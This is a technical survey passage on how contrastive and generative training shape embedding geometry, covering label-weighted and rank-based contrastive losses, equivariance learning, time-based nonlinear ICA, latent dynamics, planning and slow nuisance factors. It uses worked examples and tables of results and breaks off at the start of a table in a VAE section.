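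Dufumier, Gori and colleagues, in *Conditional Alignment and Uniformity for Contrastive Learning with Continuous Proxy Labels*, found that with many samples the contrastive loss aligns embeddings according to their labels while spreading all of them evenly over the sphere. Age can fill only one dimension of the embedding, so one way to achieve that spread is to encode other properties of the scans, including which scanner made them.

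Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning*, suspect that this spreading pressure explains their results on scanner effects. They compared several losses on one collection of 3,984 scans and on a merged set of 10,590. Their loss, L^exp, pushes each scan away from the anchor according to the difference in age, whereas the denominator of the y-aware loss does not take that difference into account.

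| Loss | Age error at new sites, one collection | Merged | Accuracy of guessing the site, one collection | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting age directly | 4.18 years | 2.43 years | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| y-aware | 4.10 | 2.53 | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| L^exp | 3.76 | 2.25 | 5.1% | 5.4% |

More data nearly halved the error in predicting age, but it also made the scanning site easier to predict from the embedding, though this effect was smallest with L^exp. On the merged data, the y-aware loss no longer beat predicting age directly.

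### Ranking instead of weighting

Zha, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-N-Contrast*, use only the order of the label differences. For an anchor i, each other sample j in the batch takes a turn as the target:

$$\ell_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}-\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\in S_{ij}}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad S_{ij}=\{k\neq i:\ |y_i-y_k|\ge|y_i-y_j|\}.$$

The score s is the similarity between two embeddings, usually their negative distance, divided by the temperature. The denominator contains only the target and the samples whose labels are at least as far from the anchor's label as the target's label is.

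For an anchor aged 20 and other samples aged 25, 40 and 70, the label differences are 5, 20 and 50, and the denominators are as follows.

| Target | Samples in the denominator | What lowers the term |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25, 40, 70 | Bringing 25 closer to the anchor than 40 and 70 |
| 40 | 40, 70 | Bringing 40 closer than 70 |
| 70 | 70 | Nothing: the fraction is 1 and the term is 0 |

The loss for this anchor depends only on its distances to the three embeddings. With a temperature of 1, four possible layouts give these values.

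| Distances of 25, 40 and 70 from the anchor | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 (25 and 40 in the wrong order) | 0.51 |
| 1, 2, 3 (evenly spaced) | 0.24 |
| 0.5, 2, 5 (in proportion to the age differences) | 0.09 |
| 5, 10, 15 (evenly spaced and stretched) | 0.004 |

The stretched layout has the lowest loss of the four even though its spacing does not depend on the ages. Stretching any correctly ordered layout far enough brings the loss towards zero.

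Zha and colleagues call a set of embeddings *δ-ordered*, for a δ between 0 and 1, if two conditions hold for every anchor. A sample whose label is closer to the anchor's than another sample's must score higher by more than 1/δ, and two samples whose labels are equally far from the anchor's must have scores that differ by less than δ. They prove that the embeddings in a batch are δ-ordered once the loss is close enough to its lower bound, and that the loss can get arbitrarily close to that bound.

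The guarantee is weaker than one about distances, because the required gap of 1/δ is the same whether the labels differ by one year or by thirty. It also doesn't determine the shape of the representation. Ages spaced evenly along a straight line satisfy the ordering for every anchor, and so do ages spaced evenly along a half circle, since the straight-line distance between two points on it grows with the angle between them. An encoder confined to a sphere can therefore get the order of ages right, although it cannot make the distances proportional to the age differences. The margin is harder to achieve on a sphere, because bounded embeddings can't fit many gaps of size 1/δ unless the temperature is very low.

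In the main test, Zha and colleagues trained the encoder with the ranking loss, froze it, and trained a small predictor on its embeddings. They used 16,488 photographs of celebrities, 1,385 EEG recordings of brain activity, 213,659 webcam images of faces and 35,417 outdoor webcam images. The table shows average errors.

| Method | Age from faces (years) | Age from EEG (years) | Gaze angle (degrees) | Temperature (degrees) |
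|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the label directly | 6.63 | 7.46 | 5.97 | 2.95 |
| Supervised contrastive loss, frozen encoder | 8.13 | 8.47 | 9.27 | 3.97 |
| Supervised contrastive loss, fine-tuned | 6.55 | 7.41 | 5.54 | 2.95 |
| Rank-N-Contrast, frozen encoder | 6.14 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 2.86 |

The frozen class-based encoder did much worse than direct prediction, as one would expect if it had thrown away the order. Rank-N-Contrast reduced the error of direct prediction by 3 to 12%. On 2,000 of the outdoor images, it also raised the rank correlation between temperature similarity and embedding similarity to 0.97, from 0.82 with direct prediction. On faces, using cosine similarity in place of distance raised the error from 6.14 to 6.51, which removes most of the gain. Fine-tuning the encoder on the age labels afterwards raised it from 6.14 to 6.36, which Zha and colleagues attribute to the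 fine-tuning disturbing the order.

Later work put the size of the label gaps back in. The ConOrd loss, which Lee, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Order Learning*, propose, gives every sample one weight for attraction and one for repulsion:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\sum_j a_{ij}e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_j b_{ij}e^{s_{ij}}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{1}{(y_i-y_j)^2+\epsilon},\quad b_{ij}=(y_i-y_j)^2,$$

up to a constant factor. For the anchor aged 20, the repulsion weights of the other three are 25, 400 and 2,500, whereas Rank-N-Contrast treats 40 and 70 alike when 25 is the target. With the same network and training procedure for all losses, the error in estimating age from faces was 2.63 years for the supervised contrastive loss, 2.53 for Rank-N-Contrast and 2.46 for ConOrd. Without an extra term that gathers samples of the same age around a common centre, ConOrd's error was 2.51, so the gap sizes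 themselves contributed little. In the paper's overview of published methods, Rank-N-Contrast has an error of 4.72 on the same photographs. The network and the training procedure therefore seem to matter far more than the choice between these losses.

### Learning how a change moves the embedding

An experimenter who controls a stimulus often knows how it changed as well as its value. Turning a grating by 15 degrees is the same change whatever the starting angle, and so is moving five centimetres along a track. Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge (2025), in *Equivariance by Contrast*, train an encoder so that each change corresponds to one matrix that acts on all embeddings. The changes should form a group, meaning they can be combined and undone. Training requires knowing only which pairs of samples have undergone the same change.

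A training step works like this.

1. Collect pairs of samples (y, y′) in which the same unknown change turned y into y′.
2. Encode all of them and find, by least squares, the matrix R that best maps the embeddings of the first members to those of the second.
3. Take a further sample that has undergone the same change, and multiply the embedding of its "before" version by R.
4. Use the result as the anchor in an InfoNCE loss based on squared distance. The positive is the sample's "after" version, and the negatives are random samples.

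Ordinary InfoNCE is the special case in which R leaves every embedding unchanged. It pulls the embeddings from before and after the change to the same point, which removes the effect of the change. Schmidt and colleagues keep that behaviour in a few dimensions reserved for properties the change does not affect, such as an object's shape.

Suppose the encoder places a grating with orientation θ at (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). Turning the grating by 15 degrees then rotates its embedding by 30 degrees, and the same rotation matrix works for every orientation. If the orientations were unevenly spaced around the circle, the same turn would move some embeddings further than others, and no single matrix would describe the change for all of them.

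A shift along a track is harder to represent with a matrix, because multiplying a position u by a fixed number cannot add five centimetres to every u. The encoder can solve this by adding a constant coordinate, since the matrix with rows (1, 5) and (0, 1) maps (u, 1) to (u + 5, 1). It can also bend the track into an arc, so that a shift becomes a rotation, or space the positions unevenly. If it embeds u, in centimetres, as the single number e^{u/100}, a five-centimetre shift multiplies the embedding by about 1.05 wherever the shift starts. Requiring one matrix per change therefore does not by itself determine the layout's shape or spacing.

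Schmidt and colleagues assume that matrices transform the true factors, that the samples vary enough, and that the trained model assigns the same matching probabilities as the true process. Under these assumptions, they prove that the encoder recovers the true factors up to an invertible linear map, and each matrix up to the same change of coordinates.

They tested this on a million synthetic pairs. The factors were points on a sphere in three dimensions, the changes were random rotations, reflections or general invertible matrices, and a random network turned the factors into observations. R² for the factors was above 0.99 in all three cases, compared with about zero for InfoNCE and 0.60 to 0.71 for the same method with a linear encoder. On small rendered images of shapes that moved and rotated, the correct transformed image was among the method's top five guesses out of 20,000 in 99.9%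 of cases, compared with 0.4% for InfoNCE. However, the method's accuracy on shape and size was 74%, compared with nearly 100% for InfoNCE, and it fell towards 20% as the number of different shapes and sizes grew.

Schmidt and colleagues also applied the method to three of the rats on the 1.6-metre track. They rounded position to the nearest centimetre and treated all pairs of windows with the same difference in position as one change. Their baseline was CEBRA, trained on the same recordings with position labels.

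| Rat | Median position error, Equivariance by Contrast | CEBRA | Agreement between repeated runs (R²), Equivariance by Contrast | CEBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achilles | about 6 cm | about 6 cm | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Gatsby | 12–14 cm | about 11 cm | 0.40–0.60 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Buddy | 13–15 cm | about 12 cm | 0.70–0.75 | 0.82–0.88 |

With shuffled labels, the error was 40 to 50 centimetres. To test for linear structure, Schmidt and colleagues fitted one linear map to all pairs of embeddings five centimetres apart, then applied it ten times to predict the embedding 50 centimetres ahead. With Equivariance by Contrast, the map fitted almost perfectly for all three rats and kept most of its accuracy over 50 centimetres. With CEBRA, the map fitted as well at five centimetres only for the rat Achilles. Over 50 centimetres, CEBRA's R² dropped below 0.75 for Achilles, and the linear trend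 largely disappeared for the other two rats.

These results come from the training windows. The linear prediction generalized to held-out windows only for Achilles, who had roughly twice as many recorded neurons as the others. The comparison also favours the method trained to produce linear maps, since CEBRA is not trained for them and keeps its embeddings on a sphere. Even with shuffled labels, the training embeddings had an orderly linear arrangement, though it did not generalize to held-out data. The loss partly produces this arrangement, just as it partly produced the even spacing of CEBRA's line.

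When the experimenters grouped pairs by position alone, they could hardly decode running direction from the embeddings. They could decode it about as well as with CEBRA once they held direction fixed within each pair and reserved embedding dimensions for it.

### Where these methods break

**Noisy labels.** If the recorded ages contain errors, some positive pairs are actually far apart in age. For class labels, *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (2025) isolates the error that wrong positives add to the loss and shows that the best encoder stays the same if this error is equal for every encoder. Noise affects continuous labels more gradually. If each recorded age has a random error with a standard deviation of two years, a person aged 25 and one aged 26 appear in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Rank-N-Contrast requires as large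 a gap between these two as between a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old, so noise in the fine ordering affects the loss as much as real differences do. The same error has little effect on a y-aware kernel with a σ of five years. Large mistakes, such as recording a 70-year-old as 20, harm both methods. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) tries to select the samples with reliable labels first.

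In Equivariance by Contrast, Schmidt and colleagues tested the effect of noise in the change itself, not of wrongly grouped pairs. With general matrices in three dimensions and 12 pairs per change, the R² of the recovered transformations fell only from 0.997 to 0.980 at the highest noise level. With three pairs per change, the theoretical minimum for fitting the matrix, recovery failed even without noise.

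When label values are unevenly sampled, the label can have almost no influence on the loss for anchors with rare values. Suppose an anchor is aged 85 and the closest other person in the batch differs in age by 15 years. With a σ of five years, that person's y-aware weight is 0.011, against 1 for the anchor's own altered copy, so the loss for this anchor is nearly ordinary InfoNCE. *Improve Representation for Imbalanced Regression through Geometric Constraints* (2025) reports that age estimates from faces get worse where examples are scarce.

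| Method | Error at common ages | At less common ages | At rare ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 6.66 years | 9.30 years | 12.61 years |
| ConR, a contrastive addition to regression | 6.51 | 8.81 | 12.04 |
| Geometric constraints on the embedding | 6.64 | 8.28 | 9.81 |

The contrastive addition hardly helped at rare ages, while the constraints cut the error by more than a fifth. The method has not been extended to labels with several dimensions. Zha and colleagues removed whole age ranges from the training data. In the missing ranges, Rank-N-Contrast reduced the error from 18.4 to 15.9 years in one test and from 15.0 to 13.1 in another. An ordered embedding thus helps fill gaps, but in the first test the error there was still more than five years higher than at ages the encoder had seen.

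Different labels can rank the same examples differently. Consider an anchor aged 40 with a test score of 10. One person is 41 with a score of 30, and another is 60 with a score of 11. The first is closer by age and the second by score, so a single distance cannot satisfy both orderings. Adding the squared differences in each label resolves the conflict if the embedding has a dimension for each label. Vock and colleagues did this for the stroke thickness and slant of digits, and the embedding explained 96% of the variance of the ideal layout. When they added the digit's class, the ideal layout needed 11 dimensions. In two dimensions, the layout was accurate within each digit (93%) but not overall (46%). The units of the labels also determine which one dominates the sum, as in CEBRA's search for positives.

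Other methods make the compromise between labels in the weights of the loss. *Anatomical Foundation Models for Brain MRIs* (2024) extends the weighted loss from age alone to several anatomical measurements. *Phenotype-Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning for ECG-CMR Representation Alignment* merges seven heart measurements into one similarity, which improved prediction of four out of five measurements over a standard contrastive loss. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (Li, Rozada and Ribeiro, 2026) instead applies Rank-N-Contrast to a separate projection of the embedding for each label.

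**Factors correlated with the label.** Real data reveal the label only roughly, so the encoder can lower its loss by using any factor that helps to guess it. If the data revealed the label exactly, such a factor would cancel out of the ideal similarity, because the label alone would decide which samples become positives. Two of the scan collections that Barbano and colleagues merged have very different mean ages, 25 in OpenBHB (standard deviation 14) and 76 in ADNI (standard deviation 7). Suppose that the anatomy in a scan points to an age of 50, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and that the encoder can tell which collection the scan came from. If all the distributions are Gaussian, the best estimate is 42 for a scan from OpenBHB and 67 for the same anatomy from ADNI. The embedding then places the two scans about 25 years apart, and its layout doesn't show that the difference comes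 from the collection.

The outdoor webcam images show that ordering can help with this. When the model was trained to predict temperature directly, its embeddings clustered by camera, but with Rank-N-Contrast they followed temperature across ten cameras. Zha and colleagues note, however, that their method cannot tell an accidental correlation between input and label from a real one. CEBRA removes a rat's identity by drawing pairs evenly from every source, but this cannot separate the scanner from age if one scanner scanned only people in their twenties and another only people in their seventies.

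## What time does to the geometry

An encoder can use a person's age or a grating's angle as a label only if somebody measured it. Time needs no extra measurement, because a recording stores its samples in order. That order gives information about any factor that changes gradually, such as a rat's position.

Hyvärinen and colleagues use time as the auxiliary variable in their theorem in two ways. The variable can be the part of the recording that a sample comes from, which helps if the factors' distributions change during the recording. It can also be the preceding samples, which help if a factor's value depends on its earlier values. A recording can have either property without the other, and each has its own training method.

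### Predicting the segment

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) presents time-contrastive learning, a method that uses changes in the factors' distributions. It has three steps.

1. Cut the series into segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label every sample with the number of its segment.
3. Train a network with a linear classifier on top to predict the label.

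After training they discard the classifier. The output of the last hidden layer, h(x), is the embedding.

With unlimited data and segments of equal length, the best classifier's score for segment τ, relative to segment 1, is log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x). Hyvärinen and Morioka assume that the log density of factor i in segment τ is λ_i(τ)q(z_i) plus a constant, where the function q stays the same and only the strength λ_i changes. For a Gaussian factor with mean zero, q(z) is −z²/2 and λ is one over the variance. As in the general proof, the term for how strongly g stretches space cancels, which leaves

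$$w_\tau\cdot h(x)+b_\tau=\sum_i\bigl[\lambda_i(\tau)-\lambda_i(1)\bigr]\,q(z_i)+\text{const}.$$

Three segments with two Gaussian factors show what the hidden layer has to compute.

| Segment | Variance of z₁ | Variance of z₂ | Log density relative to segment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.375 z₁² − 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | ½ | −0.5 z₂² + 0.35 |

The classifier is linear, so the hidden layer has to supply z₁² and z₂², or mixtures of them that linear ICA can separate. If the two variances changed but stayed equal, the classifier would need only the sum z₁² + z₂², and the factors would stay mixed. If neither variance changed, all the log densities would be equal and no classifier could beat chance. The method therefore needs statistics that change between segments in different ways for different factors.

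As in the general theory, the squares don't preserve the factors' signs. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs can be recovered in principle, because the observations with z₁ = 0 form a surface that splits the space of observations in two, with z₁ positive on one side and negative on the other. They acknowledge that this would be very hard in practice.

The first test used 20 artificial factors in segments of 512 samples. With nonlinear mixing, the method recovered the factors reasonably well, while a linear ICA method, a kernel method and an autoencoder all failed. More segments improved recovery, and more layers of mixing made it worse. The second test used recordings from 306 magnetic sensors around the heads of nine volunteers. The network learned from resting sessions cut into 12.5-second segments. A linear classifier then used the network's features to identify whether the volunteers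 were resting or were hearing, seeing or feeling something in other sessions. It was more accurate with these features than with those from any of the comparison methods. This shows that the features carry over to a new task, but not that they match the true factors, which are unknown.

Methods that rely on segment numbers need someone to choose where to cut the time series. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) calls manual cutting expensive, inaccurate and often impossible, and replaces the segment number with a hidden state that the model infers from the data.

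### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

If a rat shuttles back and forth in the same way for an hour, its positions have the same distribution in every segment, but its position is still predictable from one moment to the next. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) uses this dependence in permutation-contrastive learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish pairs of consecutive samples from pairs that match a sample with one from a random time. The optimal classifier's score is log p(x_t|x_{t−1}) − log p(x_t), the same ratio that InfoNCE learns when the positive is the next sample.

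They prove that the network recovers every factor up to a transformation of its own if the dependence over time is strong enough and sufficiently unlike that of a Gaussian process. With Gaussian factors, a linear mixture can remain. The score itself shows why. If a Gaussian factor has variance 1 and correlation ρ between successive values a and b, it contributes

$$\frac{2\rho ab-\rho^2(a^2+b^2)}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

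to the score, plus a constant. When two factors have the same ρ, the total depends only on the lengths of the two factor vectors and their dot product, and no rotation changes these. When one factor has a ρ of 0.9 and the other 0.5, a rotation does change the total, so the data can reveal the true axes. AnInfoNCE determined the axes in the same way.

Both methods assume that the factors do not influence one another at the same instant. The joints of a walking person violate this assumption, because a moving thigh carries the knee with it. *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption in a generative model and instead requires that each factor directly influence only a few others.

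### Putting the law of motion into the loss

CEBRA's time-only mode compares embeddings using a fixed similarity measure. No sample can be more similar to an anchor than one with the same embedding, so staying in place always scores as the most likely next step. This suits a factor that wanders at random. But if a factor rotates by ten degrees at every step, its most likely next position is ten degrees further on, and no arrangement of the embeddings gives that position the highest score.

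González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*, solve this by training a dynamics model F̂ together with the encoder f. The score becomes

$$\psi(x_t,x')=-\lVert \hat F(f(x_t))-f(x')\rVert^2.$$

The positive is the sample right after the anchor, and the negatives come from anywhere in the recording. The loss compares each of these samples with the anchor's predicted position one step later. In theory, the score also needs a correction for how often the system visits each state, but González Laiz and colleagues found that they could leave it out on their data.

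The theorem concerns systems that follow z_{t+1} = F(z_t) + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise. It assumes that F is invertible and that no two states give the same observation. With unlimited data, the best encoder recovers the states up to a linear map and a shift, and F̂ is the true law F written in the new coordinates. The noise determines the scale, so a factor with less noise takes up more space in the embedding, just as a smaller width s stretched the line for the track.

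The simplest dynamics model is a single matrix. For more complicated movement, González Laiz and colleagues train a bank of matrices and at each step select the one that best predicts the next state. They simulated a million samples per data set and passed each state through a random network to produce 50 observed values. As a baseline, they trained without the dynamics model, which amounts to CEBRA with time only, and then fitted one to the finished embedding. The Lorenz system in the table is a set of three equations with chaotic solutions.

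| True law | Dynamics model in the loss | R² for the states | Recovery of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | None | 73.6% | Matrix error 0.212 |
| Fixed rotation | One matrix | 99.0% | Matrix error 0.008 |
| Switching rotations | None | 76.8% | R² 85.5% |
| Switching rotations | Bank | 99.5% | R² 99.9% |
| Lorenz | None | 41.0% | R² 27.0% |
| Lorenz | One matrix | 81.2% | R² 80.3% |
| Lorenz | Bank | 94.1% | R² 93.9% |
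| Lorenz, small steps, strong noise | None | 99.7% | R² 99.9% |
| Lorenz, small steps, strong noise | Bank | 94.1% | R² 94.2% |

In the last two rows, the noise moves the state further than the law does, so the movement resembles a random walk and the baseline does better than the bank. González Laiz and colleagues think this may explain why CEBRA's time-only mode works on real recordings.

The Lorenz scores for the law are weaker evidence than they appear. González Laiz and colleagues report that the learned Lorenz dynamics did not meaningfully outperform a model that predicts no change, presumably because each step is short. The evidence that the method finds the law itself therefore comes from the fixed and switching rotations. González Laiz and colleagues also computed the scores on the training data. On the switching rotations, the method needed at least 100 samples per trial.

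### Predicting the states between two points

In *Inference via Interpolation*, Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024) ask which states lie between a known start and a known end, whereas a dynamics model predicts forward from a known state. Their positive example is a later state from the same trajectory, with the near future more likely than the distant future. The score is −½‖A f(x) − f(y)‖², where x is the anchor, y is the candidate later state and A is a learned matrix. Because A applies only to the anchor, the score can differ between the two directions, which matters when climbing a mountain is harder than sledding down it. They use a penalty to keep the embeddings' average squared length at no more than c per dimension, rather than fixing each length at one.

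The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the embeddings of the whole data set follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance c in every direction. This is plausible because InfoNCE spreads embeddings out, and the Gaussian is the most spread-out distribution for a given average squared length. The second is that training reaches the optimum, where the exponential of the score is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y).

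Write f₀ for the start's embedding. The probability density of a later embedding v is then proportional to

$$e^{-\frac12\lVert Af_0-v\rVert^2}\cdot e^{-\lVert v\rVert^2/2c}.$$

A product of two Gaussian curves is again Gaussian, and this one has mean (c/(c+1))·A f₀. If the end, with embedding f₁, is also known, a third Gaussian curve enters the product. The expected embedding of a state in between is

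$$\Bigl(\tfrac{c}{c+1}A^{\top}A+\tfrac{c+1}{c}I\Bigr)^{-1}\bigl(Af_0+A^{\top}f_1\bigr).$$

For a start at (2, 0) and an end at (0, 2), the formula gives the following.

| Matrix A | Length constraint c | Expected state in between |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Very large | (1, 1) |
| Identity | 1 | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Identity | 0.01 | (0.02, 0.02) |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | Very large | (1.41, 1.41) |

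In the first row, the expected state is the midpoint of the straight line between the start and end. With several intermediate states, their expected positions are evenly spaced along that line. A tight length constraint pulls the prediction towards the origin, whatever the start and end. With the rotation, the prediction lies on the circular arc between the two points. Linear interpolation is therefore correct only if A is close to the identity and the length constraint is loose.

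The two assumptions can't both hold exactly. The probabilities of all possible futures must add up to one. If the constant of proportionality is the same for every anchor, this requires A f(x) to have the same length for every state, but embeddings with a Gaussian distribution differ in length. For a single Gaussian factor, the mismatch becomes small when successive states are strongly correlated. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open how errors in the assumptions affect the predictions.

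One test of the predictions used a two-dimensional maze, where a simple controller that steers towards its target can reach nearby goals but not distant ones. The method computes intermediate embeddings between the start and goal, finds the recorded states with the closest embeddings, and has the controller visit these states in turn. This raised success on the hardest goals from 18% to 84%. Interpolating between principal components, a linear summary of the observations, did not help, and neither did using embeddings from VIP, a method trained to capture distances in time.

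A test in higher dimensions used recordings of people operating a simulated robot hand. Each state consists of 39 numbers when the hand opens a door and 46 when it uses a hammer. Given the first and last state of a held-out recording, the contrastive embeddings predicted the states in between more accurately than VIP, principal components or interpolation of the raw numbers. The experiment did not test whether a robot could follow the predicted states.

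### Training for straight trajectories

Interpolation along a line works better if real trajectories are straight in the embedding. Wang, Bounou and colleagues train for straightness directly in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026). Their model predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action, without using negatives. For every three consecutive embeddings, the loss includes one minus the cosine of the angle between the two steps. This term is 1 for a right-angled turn, 0.02 for an 11-degree turn, and 0 for a straight continuation.

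Wang and colleagues chose this penalty partly because they see a problem in temporal contrastive learning. If a recorded agent wanders through a maze and returns close to where it started, its first and last states are far apart in time, so a contrastive loss can push their embeddings apart although the places are close together. The penalty acts only on neighbouring steps, so a detour does less harm. After training with it, embedding distances closely matched the smallest number of steps between two places in the maze, even though the training data came from agents that took inefficient routes.

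To plan, they adjust a sequence of actions by gradient descent until the predicted final embedding is close to the goal's. For linear dynamics, they prove a link between straightness and how hard this optimization is. Let ε measure how far the dynamics are from leaving the state unchanged when there is no action. Over K steps, the planning error can be steeper in one direction than in another by a factor of up to ((1+ε)/(1−ε))^{2(K−1)}, times a constant that depends on how actions enter the dynamics. Gradient descent is slow when this factor is large. Without the constant, the factor for five steps is about 5 at ε = 0.1 and 141 at ε = 0.3.

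The table gives the percentage of goals reached when the planner fixes all its actions in advance and the goal is at most 25 steps away. The baseline is DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder whose weights stay fixed. The second column adds a small trained network that compresses DINOv2's features, and the third also adds the penalty. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

| Task | Pretrained features | With trained compression | With penalty as well |
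|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a wall | 52.7% | 80.0% | 90.7% |
| U-shaped maze | 35.3% | 44.0% | 94.0% |
| Larger maze | 40.8% | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| PushT | 56.0% | 70.0% | 77.3% |

The penalty helped on every task, but on three of the four, most of the gain came from the trained compression. Trajectories also tended to straighten in this second stage, since a straight path is easier to predict. Wang and colleagues credit part of the improvement to this straightening. With goals 50 steps away, success on PushT was 13.3% with the penalty and 3.3% with the pretrained features alone.

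Trajectory straightness is a poor way to compare the planning ability of different models. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) compared several models on a simulated task of moving a cube, and LeWorldModel had the straightest trajectories despite its lower planning success. Adding a straightening penalty to a given model can still help. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) added one to LeWorldModel and reports better planning, most clearly on a cube task and on navigation between two rooms.

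### Slow nuisance factors

A sensor whose baseline drifts at a constant rate also produces a straight trajectory. Training on time alone cannot distinguish such a drift from a factor of interest, and it tends to favour the drift because the drift changes more slowly. If a Gaussian factor has correlation ρ between anchor and positive, encoding it can lower the InfoNCE loss by at most −½ log(1 − ρ²). This limit is 0.83 for a position with ρ = 0.9 and 3.11 for a drift with ρ = 0.999.

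An ideal encoder with enough dimensions would keep both the drift and the position. In practice the number of negatives is limited, and once the drift alone can pick out the positive, adding the position hardly lowers the loss. Van den Oord and colleagues regarded the preference for slow features as an advantage, which it is when the researcher wants the slowest feature.

Hyvärinen and Morioka ran into this problem with the magnetic brain recordings. A single classifier trained to distinguish segments from all sessions and volunteers mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions. They therefore gave each session and volunteer a separate classifier on top of a shared network, so that the network only had to distinguish segments within a session, where a constant artefact does not help.

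Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, measured the effect using short videos they made of a dot moving over a noisy background. They trained models to predict the next embedding from the current one and the dot's movement, then tested whether a linear readout could locate the dot. This worked well when the noise changed in every frame. It failed when the noise stayed fixed within a video and differed between videos, both with InfoNCE and with a loss that has no negatives. Using a million training videos and tuning separately for each noise level did not prevent the failure.

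In videos of a dot moving over fixed background noise, an encoder can satisfy the InfoNCE loss by encoding only the noise. The anchor and positive then have the same embedding, because the noise does not change, and the embeddings of different videos spread evenly. By contrast, a model trained to reconstruct the images still captured the dot when the noise was moderately strong. Inverse dynamics, which predicts the action from two consecutive embeddings, worked at every noise level, because the background carries no information about how the dot moved. However, it keeps only what the actions affect, and in a test with three dots it missed useful information about the rest of the scene.

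Sobal and colleagues show that an encoder that copies noise can reach zero loss, but not that training favors such an encoder. *H-JEPA* (2026) makes this objection and develops a stronger theory, which it uses to justify adding an inverse-dynamics term. The theory does not distinguish the background from distractors that move predictably, such as a clock or a fan.

One remedy within contrastive learning is to change the negatives. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, repeated the dot experiment and added real videos of a swinging pendulum, with artificial noise that changed at a rate they controlled. The usual negatives come from other videos, so an encoder can use the noise to reject them. In two-dimensional embeddings of the pendulum, fixed noise split the ring of angles into separate clusters, one per video.

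They then took the negatives from other times in the anchor's own video. The fixed noise was the same in the positive and all the negatives, so it canceled out of the optimal similarity, as the rat's identity did in CEBRA's joint training. The ring reappeared, and the error in reading out the dot's position and the pendulum's angle was close to that of a network trained on the true values. With negatives from other videos, the error under strong fixed noise was near that of guessing.

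Taking negatives from the same video works less well when the noise changes on a timescale close to the video's length. Such noise is predictable from one frame to the next, yet it varies enough within the video to distinguish the positive from the negatives. In the dot experiment, the error for such noise fell as the videos became longer, but it never disappeared. The method also requires every video to cover most of the possible states. If a pendulum swings through more than one period, some negatives show it in the same state as the positive, and the loss pushes these frames apart.

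Electrode drift during a long session probably falls into this difficult range, because it changes within the recording. One could draw the negatives from a minute around the anchor, since drift over hours would hardly show in that time, while a rat running at half a metre per second crosses the track in about three seconds. Gulati and Nemenman's experiments did not include electrode recordings. When position labels are available, CEBRA's label-based pairs avoid most of the problem because they can join windows from different laps.

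## How generative training arranges a latent space

A contrastive encoder needs to keep only the information that helps tell positives from negatives, while a generative model has to account for the data down to each pixel or spike count. This affects which factors each model encodes in its latent space and how it arranges them.

### The two terms of a variational autoencoder

The variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together. For each sample x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance v for every latent coordinate, and these define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x). A training step draws a point z from that distribution, passes it through the decoder and compares the output with x. Training maximises

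$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

which never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the sample.

The first part, the reconstruction term, is minus the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, if the decoder models every pixel with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The second part, the prior term, penalizes the difference between the encoder's distribution and a prior p(z), usually independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. For a coordinate with encoder mean μ and variance v, the penalty is ½(μ² + v − 1 − log v), which is 1.83 for μ = 1.5 and v = 0.1. The penalty is zero if the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every sample, but the coordinate then carries no information about the sample.

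The noise in z shapes the layout of the latent space. If the latent distributions of two samples overlap, the decoder sometimes receives the same point for both, so the reconstruction error is smallest when overlapping samples look alike. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) argues that this overlap makes the latent space preserve closeness between data points. Closeness here means a small difference in pixels, whereas in a contrastive space it means a high chance of forming a positive pair.

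The β-VAE multiplies the prior term by a number β above 1. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains that this larger weight pushes the embeddings as a whole towards independent coordinates, which helps to separate the factors, but also limits how much information z carries about each sample. In one test with images of a blob that moved in two directions, an ordinary VAE spread the blob's position over four coordinates, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

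### Why small factors can disappear

Suppose that small photographs differ in three independent factors: the shade of a wall that covers 3,000 pixels, the shade of a table top that covers 500, and the brightness of a warning light that covers 4. Assume for simplicity that the decoder is linear and that a change of one standard deviation in a factor shifts each of its pixels by one standard deviation of that pixel's noise. Encoding a factor that affects m pixels then improves the reconstruction term by m/2 on average and increases the penalty from the prior term by ½ log(1 + m).

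| Factor | Pixels | Gain in reconstruction term | Cost in prior term | InfoNCE gain if pairs share all three factors | InfoNCE gain if pairs share only the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
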